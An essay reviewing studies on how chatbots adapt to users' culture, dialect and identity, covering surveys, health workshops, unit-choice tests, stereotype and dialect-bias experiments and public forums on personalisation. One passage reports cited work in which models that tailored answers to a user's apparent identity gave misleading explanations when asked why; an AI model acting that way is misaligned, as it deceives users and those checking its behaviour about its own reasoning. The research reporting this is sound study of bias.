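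In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed open-ended answers from the PRISM survey, in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. No other value reached a quarter: 23% asked for helpfulness or friendliness and 22% for politeness.

People who asked for the same thing sometimes meant different things by it. Some thought a truthful AI should cite experts, while others thought it should state unpopular views. Of the 229 respondents who mentioned human-likeness, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. One respondent wanted the AI to use "Gen Z lingo" to be funnier, and others wanted it to avoid slang.

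Region predicted some of these wishes, but so did gender and education, and the differences were of similar size. After controlling for other characteristics, the researchers found the following gaps:

| Group | Request | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Germanic Europe | Caution, such as admitting uncertainty | +21 |
| Nordic countries | Customisation | +19 |
| Latin America | Truthfulness | −13 |
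| Men | Helpfulness or friendliness | −13 |
| Graduate or professional degree | Politeness | −11 |
| Graduate or professional degree | Truthfulness | +11 |

Designing a chatbot around nationality but ignoring education therefore leaves out a predictor that may matter about as much. Even the largest difference in the table is a poor basis for assumptions about an individual. Only 18% of all respondents asked for caution. Adding the 21-point difference for Germanic Europe gives about 39%, so most people there probably didn't mention it.

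People who didn't mention politeness may still want it, and may have left it out because chatbots are already polite. The regional differences are also tentative, since Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had no predictions to test and the sample included only one African country. Human-likeness may have been more controversial here than in the ten-country study because people had to raise the subject themselves. Those who do so probably have stronger views, for or against, than people who tick "more humanlike" after a pleasant chat.

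The written answers also show that one person can want different behaviour at different times. Many respondents attached conditions to their requests, such as that the AI should not sound human unless asked to. A survey that records only whether a person likes humanlike AI would count someone who gave that answer as an opponent and miss the exception.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* found similar variety in interviews with 80,508 users of its chatbot Claude in 159 countries. Claude conducted the interviews and sorted each person's main wish into one of nine categories. The most common, doing better work, accounted for 19%. People also tended to have both hopes and fears about AI. An Israeli lawyer who saved time by having AI review contracts worried about losing the ability to read without it. A designer could hardly have predicted either the benefit or the worry from the lawyer's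 nationality alone. The participants were all volunteers who already used Claude, and they mostly talked about what AI should do for them rather than how it should behave.

### Health advice and local circumstances

Adaptation can affect whether a person is able to follow health advice at all. For *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world*, Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2025) held eight workshops with 108 people in Peru, Argentina and Latin American communities in Britain. The participants, a mix of ordinary citizens and health or computing professionals, made up stories about drawings of people discussing health, then considered what a chatbot could add.

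Many of the stories involved family. A participant in Lima said that clinics often turn away older people who come alone, and that staff ask whether they have children. In Huancayo, in the Peruvian Andes, citizens described young wives who move in with their in-laws, and older relatives who may see no need for a health centre because they gave birth at home themselves. A chatbot that tells such a woman to make an appointment may give medically sound advice that she can't act on by herself.

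Other needs were more about money and geography than values. Participants wanted to know which services were available nearby and which tests to ask for. One group of professionals suggested a chatbot for people with coeliac disease that would list suitable local foods and their prices. Another participant warned that dietary advice from one country can't be reused in another without changes. Citizens in Huancayo wanted the service to work through WhatsApp, which needs little bandwidth.

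Peters and colleagues conclude that culture can't be separated from economics, politics and local logistics. Their conclusion makes "culture" a very broad term, but it describes the problem well. A recommendation to eat salmon twice a week may fail in a mountain village because people don't like salmon, can't afford it or have no shop that sells it. A developer who looked only for differences in taste would miss the problems of price and availability.

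Some participants also insisted that a chatbot should not diagnose illnesses, prescribe drugs or pretend to be human. Professionals in Córdoba worried that a company could use a chatbot's empathetic manner to sell unnecessary services, and others feared that clinics would use chatbots to reduce contact with staff. Evidently, people can want a chatbot to understand local life and still want it to have a small role.

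The workshops identified needs but did not test whether adaptation meets them. Participants tried the chatbot GPT-3.5, which played a character from their stories, such as a patient, instead of giving them adapted health advice. Participants in Argentina noticed that it understood local slang, including a word for casual sex. This suggests that regional vocabulary was already a smaller problem than a lack of knowledge about people's circumstances.

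In *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa*, Lebese and Tsibolane (2026) call cultural adaptation "a prerequisite for effectiveness." They reviewed 52 studies of mental health chatbots, only one of which examined an African setting. A quarter of the studies involved explicit cultural adaptation, and most of the chatbots worked only in English.

The argument is plausible for mental health because people describe distress in very different ways, and a chatbot has little to go on except the user's words. Other medical settings also have measurements, such as temperature, that mean the same thing in any language. A mental health chatbot may not recognise an isiZulu or Kiswahili idiom for despair, or may misread a spiritual explanation of suffering, which could be dangerous if the person is in crisis.

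Lebese and Tsibolane describe two successful adaptations. A Thai chatbot for older people drew on Buddhist principles and traditional idioms, which improved trust, and in a project in Peru, Quechua-speaking adolescents helped design the tool. These cases show that adapted chatbots can work, but to show that adaptation is necessary, researchers would need to compare adapted and unadapted versions of the same chatbot with similar users. Their review also reports that chatbots reduced anxiety and depression in various studies, although most of the reviewed systems had little or no cultural adaptation. Many of those users may have shared the designers' culture, so these results don't show that the same chatbots would help in Africa.

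The value of a chatbot also depends on what other help is available. Africa has fewer than two mental health professionals per 100,000 people. Someone with no access to a therapist might benefit from a rather foreign chatbot, provided that it understands her, recognises an emergency and runs on her phone. Lebese and Tsibolane point out that expensive data and unreliable electricity may exclude people however well a chatbot suits their culture.

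### Discussing politics with a chatbot

An experiment on political discussion shows that adaptation can be hard to provide even when designers intend it. In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans but fails…*, Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025) had 316 Americans and 289 people from Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua talk to a chatbot based on Meta's Llama model. Participants discussed contested subjects such as abortion and genetically modified crops in English, Spanish or Portuguese.

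The chatbot had three versions. Two were deliberative, presenting arguments that people in a country make for and against a policy. Only one of these was culturally aligned, with instructions to represent views from the participant's own country. The third version stubbornly defended one side. Before and after the conversation, participants completed a questionnaire on intercultural empathy, the ability to understand and feel with people from other cultures.

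The positive result for Americans was indirect and came from the deliberative chatbot that was *not* culturally aligned. Americans who talked to this version reacted more positively during the conversation, and those who reacted more positively had higher empathy afterwards. This is weaker evidence than a simple rise in empathy compared with the other versions, because people who are already open to other cultures may also enjoy such conversations more. The researchers found no comparable link among Latin Americans.

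It makes sense that an unaligned chatbot could do better on this measure, since an American who wants to understand how Mexicans think about abortion will probably learn more from Mexican arguments than from American ones. Cultural alignment helps people who want advice that fits their own lives, but it can hinder those who want to hear an unfamiliar point of view.

Latin Americans were more likely than Americans to label the aligned chatbot culturally unknowledgeable, even though it replied in their language and had instructions to represent their country. They also called the chatbots disrespectful more often, whichever version they talked to. A Brazilian participant compared a reply about genetically modified crops to a school exam essay. A Colombian wanted more about farmers' incomes and access to foreign markets, though this complaint may be more about a shallow answer than about culture.

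Villanueva and colleagues blame gaps in the model's training data, only about 5% of which was in languages other than English. If they are right, the participants objected to how poorly the model adapted, and not to adaptation itself. Newer models may be more accurate about Colombian farming. Still, the experiment shows that people may not recognise themselves in a model's output even when the model is told to represent their country.

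### When a national average helps

Apart from what users say they want, one argument for adaptation is that a chatbot that treats everyone the same still has a manner shaped by some culture. In *Culture is Everywhere*, Oh and colleagues argue that even the idea of a good answer depends on culture. Western readers, for instance, tend to prefer concise, linear writing, while readers in some East Asian countries may favour a style that moves between opposing points. A model that always writes in the first style suits Western users and leaves others to adjust.

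Oh and colleagues also take seriously the usual objection that a nation is too varied to have a single viewpoint. They discuss research on ChatGPT's tendency to frame gun control around individual liberty. That framing is typically American, but many Americans care more about public safety. A chatbot that used this framing to sound American would misrepresent them and might encourage foreigners to think that all Americans agree.

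A cultural group's average can predict a person's preferences poorly, but still better than another group's average does. Ge and colleagues' figures allow an estimate of the difference. A designer who used the European American average to guess how much connection each Chinese respondent wants would typically be off by about 1.5 points on the five-point scale. Using the Chinese average would reduce the typical error to about 0.9. For guesses about how much control each respondent wants, the error would fall only from about 1.0 to 0.9, so knowing the respondent's culture would hardly help.

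This suggests that designers should use national averages only as starting points, and only where groups differ considerably in what they want. Even then, the averages will be far off for many users. A chatbot that started from the Chinese average for friendliness would be too friendly for many Chinese users and not friendly enough for others.

A person's country tells you much more about their circumstances than their personality. Nearly everyone in Huancayo has the same clinics and pharmacies nearby, whatever they think about talking to machines, so a health chatbot can safely use that information for all of them. It should be more careful about assuming that Peruvians make medical decisions with their families, even though the workshops offer some support for this.

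In the same workshops, health professionals said that patients sometimes hide the truth because they don't want relatives to find out, and citizens in Huancayo described how a young woman with HIV might face prejudice from her family. A chatbot that urged her to discuss the diagnosis with her in-laws because that is the local custom could do her serious harm. Her wish for secrecy is also part of life in Huancayo, and a chatbot designed around the average family would be least useful to people who can't confide in their families.

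The chatbot could instead ask whether she wants anyone else involved, which would be safer than guessing from her dialect or location. But people differ in how they like to be asked. A direct question that seems considerate in Lima might offend an Indigenous Australian, so even a chatbot that asks needs some knowledge of culture first.

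## How a system decides to adapt

A chatbot that asked about every unit, custom and turn of phrase would be exhausting, so developers have to decide much of this in advance. They can give everyone the same default, have the system follow the language of each message, let users choose in the settings, or have the system guess the user's culture from clues such as a name or location.

An invented user, Ayşe, helps to compare these policies. She is a nurse who grew up in Graz, Austria, texts her friends in Styrian dialect and is on holiday in Naples. A system could guess that her culture is Turkish from her name, Italian from her location or Austrian from her dialect.

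### Four policies

A single default works best when nearly everyone wants the same thing, as with the emails for which most of Sandoval and colleagues' respondents wanted only SAE. It needs no information about the user and treats everyone who asks the same question the same way. Still, every default suits some people better than others. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta credits a public consultation with helping it choose a more neutral default for its AI agents. But a reply has to be in some variety and a price in some currency, so "neutral" can easily end up meaning whatever the developers are used to.

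Replying in the language the user writes in works well when the languages are clearly different. Ayşe can ask one question in German and the next in English without opening a menu. The typical mistake is to assume that people want to read the same variety they write. Many German dialect speakers want a system to understand their dialect but not to answer in it, so automatic dialect replies would annoy them even if the system always detected the dialect correctly. Detection will also sometimes fail, as the student in the Caribbean found when a message in Papiamentu got a reply in Spanish.

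A switch lets the user decide, and it was the most popular choice for assistants among the Black Americans surveyed. It suits people with a firm, lasting preference, such as someone learning Low German who wants every reply in it. But it doesn't help people who never open the settings, and a single setting is too crude for someone who wants dialect in texts and the standard in emails. The menu may also lack the right option. If it offers only "Austrian", Ayşe might get replies that sound Viennese.

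Guessing is most useful when a clue gives the right answer for nearly everyone. If Ayşe needs an ambulance, her location is enough to find the right number, because the number depends on which country she is in. But her location is a poor guide to the language she wants, and her name is a poor guide to what she eats. She would notice at once if the chatbot replied in Italian, but she would probably never find out if her name affected what salary it told her to ask for.

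### Units of measurement

Units are among the safest things to guess because they are mostly uniform within a country and users can see when a guess is wrong. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) introduces CAPRI, a dataset of conversations for testing whether models choose units well.

Each conversation concerns a picture, such as one of a thermometer, and ends with a question about it. The researchers wrote versions for users from ten countries. In some, the user gives no hint of where they are from. In others, they mention one or two details, such as buying the thermometer from the French retailer Fnac, or they state their country. For the same picture, a model should answer 40 °C to a French user and 104 °F to an American. The instructions asked for an answer that suited the user but did not tell the models to work out the country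 first. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models directly where the user was from.

The best model in each of four families identified the user's country around 80% of the time with one hint and almost always with two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. When the researchers told the models to identify the user's background before answering, the larger models nearly closed the gap. They could evidently identify both the user's country and the units people use there, but didn't combine the two unless prompted.

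An instruction to consider the user's origin before every answer is easy to add to a product, but it could do harm. The model will also consider origin when someone asks about a salary, where it should make no difference.

The test included only one closed model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google built for speed, so the best current models may well do better. Native informants who played the chatbot also made mistakes, choosing the right unit a little over 85% of the time for users from their own country and about 75% of the time for Americans. The conversations were in English, but a small test with translations gave a similar result. The models still didn't always use the right units, even though the language made the country obvious.

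Without any hints, the models often declined to name a country, and when they did name one, it was most often the United States. They usually gave prices in dollars but measurements in metric units, which most Americans don't use in daily life. This combination would suit Ecuador, which uses both, better than any of the ten countries in the test.

Miao and colleagues also tried questions with no official answer, such as whether 6 pm is afternoon or evening. Three of the larger models changed their answers only about 6 to 9% of the time when given hints about the user's country. It is hard to say whether more change would be better, since people within a country also disagree about when evening starts.

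CAPRI measures only what models do and assumes that users want the units of their home country. That assumption is usually reasonable, but an American who has moved to Paris needs Celsius to set a French oven.

### Names, hobbies and other clues to identity

Models sometimes act too readily on clues about who the user is. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated 14,000 conversations between users and three small open models. The users asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing by friends. In some conversations, they mentioned things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asians or beer with men. The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier, to estimate from a model's internal activity which group it had assigned the user to. They also asked the models questions whose answers would reveal this.

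All three models made assumptions about users who had said nothing about themselves, especially about their gender and race. Sometimes a stereotype overrode what the user had said. A user who said he was a man and then talked about designing clothes could end up represented in the model as a woman. The researchers countered this by adjusting the model's internal activity towards the stated identity, but ordinary users can't.

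Users may not notice that a model is tailoring its answers to them. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model gave longer and more detailed answers to users it took for men. They also cite work in which models that had tailored their answers to a user's apparent identity gave misleading explanations when asked about it, so users may not find out by asking the chatbot.

One might at least expect a model to treat a group consistently, however it learns that the user belongs to it. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice. They chose questions whose correct answers don't depend on race or gender, and gave GPT-5.2 and two small open models one of four clues about the user:

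| Clue | Example for a Black user |
|---|---|
| Name | A stored note that the user's name is Tyrone |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days" |
| Chat history | An earlier conversation by a Black American |
| Direct statement | A stored note that the user is a Black male |

For each question, they calculated how far the clue moved the answer:

shift = average answer with the clue − average answer without it

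If each clue had affected the model only by indicating that the user was Black, all the clues should have shifted the same answers in the same direction. Names and direct statements had fairly similar effects, with an average correlation of 0.84 between their shifts. The shifts from African American English (AAE) differed more, and their average correlation with the other clues' shifts was only 0.49.

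The shifts depended more on the kind of clue than on the user's group. The same kind of clue produced almost identical shifts for Black and white users (0.98), while different kinds of clue for the same group produced less similar shifts (0.66). Part of the effect may therefore come from adding any note or conversation, whatever it reveals about the user.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If a model suggested $5,000 less to every Black user, the correlation would still be perfect, so Tonneau and colleagues also compared average outcomes. Dialect and direct statements often produced differences between Black and white users, while names and chat histories produced little or no difference. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some clues made a favourable answer more likely for Black users and others made it less likely.

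The dialect test reworded the question itself, while the other tests placed a clue before an unchanged question. Some of the shift may therefore be a reaction to particular words rather than to the user's apparent race. Someone who writes in AAE would be affected either way. A company also can't conclude that its chatbot treats AAE speakers fairly just because it responds the same way to typically Black and white names.

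### What a dialect setting might give away

When users state their preference in a setting, the system doesn't have to guess it, but their answer also gives the model a label for them. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, compared the effects of such a label with those of dialect text.

They described two writers to ten models, one who wrote Standard German and one who wrote one of seven regional varieties, including Bavarian and Low German. In one condition, the models saw only a label, such as "writes in Bavarian dialect". In the other, they saw a passage from a dialect Wikipedia and its Standard German translation, without labels. The models then had to match adjectives to the writers or make decisions about them, such as which one to send to a recruitment stall for psychiatrists and which to one for farmworkers.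 For the decisions, the bias score was:

bias = (decisions that fit the stereotype − decisions that go against it) ÷ all decisions

A score of 0 means no overall bias, and 0.9 means that 95 out of 100 decisions fit the stereotype. On the questions about education, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93 when given labels, and GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 when given text. Random typing errors in Standard German generally produced less bias than dialect did, so mistakes alone don't explain the dialect bias.

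Labels usually had a stronger effect than text. In the decision tasks, 52 of 60 comparisons between the two showed a significant difference, and the label led to more bias in 88% of those. By contrast, earlier research on race found little bias when a prompt stated that someone was Black and much more when the person wrote in AAE. One likely reason is that developers train models to avoid open racism, while dialect bias, as Bui and colleagues note, has received little attention. The passages may also have weakened the stereotype, since writing an encyclopedia article in Bavarian shows that a person is literate.

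In the experiment, the models had to choose between two strangers, knowing almost nothing about them except their dialect. If Ayşe told a chatbot about her nursing qualifications, her dialect would presumably matter much less. Still, the result raises a concern about settings menus that include the question "Which dialect do you speak?" If the system adds her answer to every conversation, the model gets much the same label as in the experiment. She might select Styrian so that a voice assistant understands her, and later get worse career advice as a result. Leaving the question out wouldn't fully protect her, because text written in dialect also led to bias.

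A better menu would let users choose what the system should do, with separate options for understanding Austrian dialects and for replying in one. The speech recogniser could use the first option without passing it to the language model, and the second could apply only to conversations the user chose. A request for Styrian replies would still suggest that the user speaks Styrian, and nobody appears to have tested how much bias this design would remove.

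### What people think of being guessed at

The studies of units, stereotypes, identity clues and German dialects measured only model behaviour, not how users felt about a system drawing conclusions about them.

The most direct evidence on how users want a system to decide comes from a November 2025 forum where 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Participants received balanced briefings, talked in small groups and questioned experts. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones, but they wanted users to tell the agent directly how to adapt rather than have it infer this from the user's location or language. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes this as a preference for asking about norms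 over making assumptions.

Neither summary gives percentages, so the majorities could have been large or small. Meta co-organised the forum and has an interest in personalised AI, so the support for tailoring warrants some caution. The resistance to automatic inference is more convincing because guessing would probably be easier for the companies.

Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that an earlier forum, with 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, also found more support for culturally or regionally tailored agents than for standardised ones. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants preferred making active choices about what an AI remembers over having a default setting or being asked only once. A box that users tick when they sign up would therefore probably not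 satisfy them.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 forum, which is the best source of detailed figures. The forum involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The table shows the percentage in favour of each proposal after the discussions.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 30 | 25 | 38 | 34 |
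| Use past conversations if the user is informed | 78 | 74 | 84 | 75 |
| Same, and the user can see and delete the history | 83 | 81 | 88 | 78 |
| Personalise with data such as online activity | 65 | 32 | 59 | 43 |
| Same, with the user's permission | 83 | 58 | 80 | 71 |
| Prioritise standardised responses that use no such data | 61 | 57 | 57 | 65 |

Telling users that the system draws on their past conversations raised support for this by 41 to 50 percentage points. Letting them see and delete those conversations added only another 3 to 7 points. Permission also mattered a great deal for the use of online activity, especially in Germany and the US, where most people supported it only with permission. Discussion reduced support for using past conversations without informing the user by 7 to 11 points in every country.

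Most people in each country supported personalisation with permission, and most also supported standardised responses, so at least 15% of Germans and 44% of Brazilians must have favoured both. They may have wanted a standard default that users could choose to change. Some may also have agreed with any proposal that sounded reasonable, since they rated each one separately.

The wording probably influenced the results. The proposals about past conversations described the purpose as offering "the best user experience", which few people would oppose, and the phrase "even if the user is not informed" sounds underhand. The questions were also about data in general, and people may feel differently about a conclusion drawn from the way they write. The graduate student who disliked ChatGPT's imitation of her community's language felt it was making assumptions about her, even though she had given it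 the text herself.

These attitudes suggest a middle course between asking and guessing, in which the system guesses and tells the user what it assumed. A chatbot could give Ayşe an answer for Austria and add that she can change the country if that is wrong. She would have to read only one extra line. This would be less suitable for dialect or ethnicity, because being told what a machine has inferred about you could be worse than getting a standard reply.

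### Limits set by developers

However a system decides to adapt, its developer can also limit what the adaptation may change. In *Our approach to localization*, OpenAI commits to letting localisation in consumer products like ChatGPT affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. The document predates the October 2026 update of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave.

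Under this rule, ChatGPT could answer Ayşe in Austrian German and use euros, but it couldn't give her a gentler account of Austrian history than it gives a user in Israel. Changing a salary recommendation based on the user's name would also seem to break the spirit of the rule, because it changes the substance of the advice. The rule is harder to enforce in that case, since nobody has asked the model to adapt and the change shows up only when researchers compare many conversations.

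Some local adaptation has to change the content. In the 2023 forum, between 62 and 75% of participants in each country wanted chatbots to cite the user's local media and national organisations, even where these contradicted the chatbot maker's values. Only 30 to 44% wanted chatbots to draw on national organisations' perspectives regardless of their record on human rights. Both positions are compatible with OpenAI's limit in many cases. If Ayşe asks when to vaccinate her child, the chatbot can give her the Austrian schedule without changing what it tells her about how well the vaccine works.
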